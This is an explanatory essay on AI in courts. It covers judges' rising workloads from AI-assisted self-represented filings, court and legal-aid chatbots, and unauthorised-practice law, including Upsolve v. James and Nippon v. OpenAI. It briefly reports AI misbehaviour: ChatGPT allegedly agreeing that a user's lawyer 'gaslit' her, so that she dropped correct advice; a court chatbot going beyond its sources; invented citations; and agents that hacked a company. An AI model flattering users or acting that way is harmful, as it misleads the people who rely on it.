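Judges report heavier workloads, though AI is only one cause. Susan Griffin, a judge on British Columbia's Court of Appeal, wrote in October 2026 that courts increasingly receive long filings full of legal-sounding nonsense, some of which she suspects AI wrote. "Judges are a limited human resource", she wrote, and they will not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) also quotes Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who has heard similar complaints from other Canadian judges and tribunal members. A Vancouver lawyer told Mach that the city's courts already had too few judges to hear daily applications, for several reasons.

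In Colorado, Chief Magistrate Judge Scott Varholak said on 2 December 2026 that his docket had grown from 252 cases in 2016, when he joined the court, to 534. According to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026), he expects the whole court to receive 7,000 civil cases this year, up from the usual 3,500. He blames AI-assisted suits by people without lawyers and petitions from detained immigrants. About 100 petitions arrive each week, or 5,200 over a full year, so they could account for the entire increase. The self-represented cases matter more for magistrate judges like Varholak, who no longer handle the petitions. He says AI-assisted filings are longer and litigants now object to routine rulings that people rarely contested before.

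Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge of a federal court in New York, has seen better complaints and better-informed responses to motions to dismiss, but also a persuasive brief that cited cases that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. A clearer complaint takes less time to read, so some AI use probably saves judges work, though judges have little reason to remark on clearer filings.

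Shah and Levy provide the best measure of the extra work. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases had 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than they did on average before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, so most of the increase comes from additional cases. A court that used to get 100 self-represented cases with 1,690 entries would now get roughly 187 cases with 4,360 entries. Cases in which both sides have lawyers are still about four-fifths of federal filings, so courts' total workload has grown by much less than 158%.

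About a third of self-represented cases still end within 180 days, so the number left open after six months in this court would have risen from about 67 to about 125. A 180-day window can't show whether those cases now take longer to finish. So far judges have kept up with the cases that end quickly, mostly by dismissal, but any delay would be more likely to appear in the cases that need closer attention.

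Only Congress can add federal district judges, and it has added few in decades. The judiciary itself can create more posts for magistrate judges and law clerks, who do much of the work on self-represented cases, but Congress must fund the posts.

### AI for judges and clerks

Courts could also use AI to read filings faster. In a Northwestern University survey reported in Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), just over 22% of judges said they used AI tools weekly or daily. According to the R Street Institute, magistrate judge Allison Goddard uses an AI model to search case records, and Xavier Rodriguez, a district judge in Texas, uses one to summarise testimony and draft questions for hearings. Neither lets AI make decisions that call for discretion, such as bail. State courts are more cautious. Only 17% use generative AI and 70% forbid employees to use it for court business, although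 68% had staff shortages in the past year.

A summary could help the worker if it shows the remark on page nine to a judge who has only a few minutes for her complaint. But an error in the summary would be harder for her to catch. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey have withdrawn rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and other AI errors. People without lawyers are less likely to notice such errors in an order against them.

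The National Center for State Courts suggests that courts use AI to check whether filings contain what the law requires. Whom this helps depends on whose filings the software checks and when. A check on debt buyers' requests for default judgment, like the assistant in the Los Angeles study, protects people who never respond. If the software reviewed the worker's complaint before she filed it and flagged that the agency's notice was missing, it would help her too. If it rejected the complaint after she filed it, she could miss her 90-day deadline while fixing it.

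Rodriguez and two other judges founded the Judicial AI Consortium to train colleagues. ACEDS's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that the consortium's members want courts to change how they manage cases and offer safe AI tools instead of trying to limit access.

### Forms and court-run assistants

Courts have long helped laypeople with standard forms. A form shows people which facts matter, which a blank page and a chatbot both tend not to do. New York, for example, has a simple form for answering debt collection suits. People using it must still decide which defences apply to their case. Court staff cannot tell them, because staff may generally give legal information, such as the deadline for an answer, but not advice, such as which defence to choose. A court-run chatbot has to follow the same rule.

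Alaska's court system has tried to build an AI assistant, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), to answer questions about probate, the process of settling a dead person's affairs, which families often handle without a lawyer. LawDroid, a legal technology company, built AVA to answer only from the court's own probate material, but it sometimes went beyond those sources. When testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, though the state has no law school. NBC News reported in January 2026 that the project, planned for three months, had taken more than a year. The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because checking the answers took too long. Running the tool cost about 11 cents for 20 questions in one set-up, so nearly all the cost was in people's time.

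A sixteen-question test is too small to show how often AVA is wrong, and accuracy on test questions would not show whether families file better papers. The project mainly shows what a careful court has to pay for. AVA's answers carry the court's authority, and someone given a wrong deadline can lose her case.

Legal aid groups face fewer constraints because they employ lawyers. Housing Court Answers, a New York non-profit, offers a chatbot named Roxanne that answers tenants' questions about repairs, using material from the organisation's housing specialists. The answers are specific to New York City, but nobody seems to have compared the results of tenants who used the chatbot with those of tenants who did not.

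AI may do more for legal aid by helping its staff. For *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave about 90 legal aid workers paid AI tools for up to two months. Nine in ten said they became more productive, and a randomly chosen group that received extra support reported better results than the rest. These are the workers' own impressions, not counts of clients served. But if AI lets a lawyer handle five evictions in the time four used to take, the fifth tenant gets someone who can speak for her in court, which none of the chatbots can do.

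### Narrow tools or general chatbots

The Colorado Judicial Branch subcommittee recommends narrow, well-tested tools over general legal advice, in an outline of working proposals that the state has not adopted. It argues that laypeople are the users least able to detect an AI mistake or repair the damage, so the tool should do as much of the checking as possible. The tool should cover a defined set of questions in one state, decline anything else, and make sure it has enough facts before it answers. Every legal statement should link to a source that a lawyer has reviewed. When a question is beyond the tool, it should connect the user to a person, such as one of the "Sherlocks" who help the public in Colorado's courthouses, rather than only show a disclaimer.

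The subcommittee also wants tools to lay out options without steering people towards one. A system designed to get the best result might push a tenant to settle when she would rather fight if she understood her position. Elsewhere the outline proposes auditing tools by whether their users win cases they should win. These aims can conflict, because a tool that respects a tenant's choice to fight a weak case will look worse in the audit.

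The strongest objection to specialised legal chatbots is that general ones may already be better. Markovich (2026) writes in *Scaling Justice* that leading general models routinely beat legal chatbots that organisations spent heavily on a year or two earlier, for tasks such as explaining a procedure or finding the next step. Markovich runs a trade association for justice technology companies, some of which sell specialised tools, so this conclusion does not obviously suit her members. She argues that people should judge AI against the realistic alternative, which is often no help. Tom Martin, LawDroid's chief executive, replies that good sources and tone still matter, especially when an organisation is liable for the answers.

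Part of this disagreement is about timing. A court that takes a year to test a chatbot will release it on an old model, and ChatGPT may have improved several times by then. But the Vals AI results suggest that a model's sources matter as much as the model, and a court can supply good sources without building a chatbot. It could keep its forms, deadlines and local rules up to date and publish them in a format that any chatbot can read. This would help people who would never use the court's own tool, and a tenant would be less likely to get last year's deadline.

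The outline concedes that people will choose ChatGPT if the official tool is slower or asks them to create an account. It proposes putting links to trusted tools in eviction notices and debt collection letters. These links could reach people who do not think to ask for help, but only if they open the letter. The outline also warns that with too many warnings and checks, only sophisticated users will benefit, which is hard to reconcile with its own long list of safeguards. The safeguards that seem most worth keeping are the questions about missing facts and the referral to a person, because general chatbots serve laypeople worst when facts are missing or decisions are difficult.

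### Who may give legal advice

Most American states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law, meaning legal advice or representation by someone without a licence. People may represent themselves, so the ban affects those who help them. In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice, and the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation and speaking for someone in court, to authorised people.

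American bans on practising law without a licence grew out of two motives, protecting clients and protecting lawyers from competition. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recalls that in the mid-1800s some states let almost any adult citizen practise law. Others protected clients from unlicensed representatives, and an Illinois court in 1841 wrote of "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". By the end of the century, companies were doing legal paperwork without lawyers, and lawyers faced new competition. In 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. Both motives still shape the argument over the bans. Clients cannot easily judge legal advice, and a licensed lawyer can lose the licence for giving it badly. But the bans also protect lawyers' market, and someone who cannot afford a lawyer may get no advice at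 all.

Besides banning unlicensed practice, regulators can protect users by policing deceptive advertising. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer", alleging that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in early 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a human lawyer. It can still offer legal help if it describes the help truthfully. This approach would be harder to apply to ChatGPT, because its maker does not market it as a lawyer.

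*Upsolve v. James* is about whether a state can ban free legal advice from trained volunteers. Upsolve, the non-profit behind one of the debt guides, wants to train people such as John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, to advise neighbours on New York's answer form. In 2022 a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing its ban against them. The Second Circuit set that order aside in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). It held that the ban regulates speech but does not target particular content, so the ban has to pass only intermediate scrutiny (Keckley, 2025, *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching*).

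In March 2026 Judge Kaplan dismissed Upsolve's suit (*Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*). He found that New York has a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent or unethical representation and that its rules are narrow enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026). The Supreme Court had declined to step in, and by June the case was back at the Second Circuit. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief* for Upsolve says the main issue is now whether the state must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone. In *Upsolve v. James*, a brief from the libertarian Cato Institute, Berry and Greenberg (2026) argue that New York makes a conversation a crime solely because of its content.

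The state's argument seems weak for this service. Few people sued over debts have a lawyer, so the volunteers would mostly help people who would otherwise get no advice, and the form limits the mistakes they can make. It is also odd that a pastor breaks the law by telling a neighbour to tick the box for an expired debt, while ChatGPT gives the same advice every day and New York has not stopped it. Small, careful organisations are the most likely to ask permission and obey a refusal, so the ban may discourage the supervised help that the Colorado subcommittee wants.

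The insurer Nippon's suit against OpenAI raises the question of whether the ban applies to a chatbot's maker. Nippon alleges that Graciela Dela Torre showed ChatGPT her lawyer's emails and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and that ChatGPT said he had. She then fired her lawyers and filed the motions described earlier. According to Kalish, an unlicensed friend who did what ChatGPT did would clearly have broken Illinois law. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that improves access to justice and cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. It also cites OpenAI's own report on an incident in which AI agents hacked another company, where OpenAI described the agents as knowing facts and acting on them. The case was still pending in October 2026.

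Nippon sued under the older law against unlicensed individuals practicing law, not the 1917 ban on corporations practicing law, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. A ruling may therefore settle less than the attention to the case suggests.

Dela Torre's case is a better argument for regulation than Upsolve's volunteers are. Her lawyer correctly told her that she had signed away her claim, and according to Nippon, the chatbot talked her out of following that advice. But her opponent, Nippon, is the one suing the chatbot's maker. If Nippon wins, a landlord or lender facing too many motions could sue too, and the maker might respond by refusing to draft court papers for anyone. That would widen the entry gap, while lawyers would keep their professional tools.

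Making the companies liable to users would protect people like Dela Torre with less risk of that. The Colorado outline raises the idea of holding platforms liable when their general-purpose tools cause harm through inaccurate guidance. When Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Liability could still make companies more cautious, but having to compensate users for wrong deadlines would give them a reason to get deadlines right.

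A few states have loosened their rules. Arizona has let people who are not lawyers own law firms since 2021, though lawyers still give the advice. Utah went further in 2020 with a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial that its Supreme Court has extended to August 2027. Approved companies may offer legal services that the usual rules forbid, including through software, if they regularly report what they provide and any complaints. The regulator watches riskier services more closely, and software that works without a lawyer is among the riskiest. Complaints miss some of the harm, because a tenant who never learns that she had a defence will not complain about missing it. A state could measure harm better by having lawyers review a random sample of the advice. This would also provide evidence on whether such advice does harm, which the two sides in *Upsolve* dispute.
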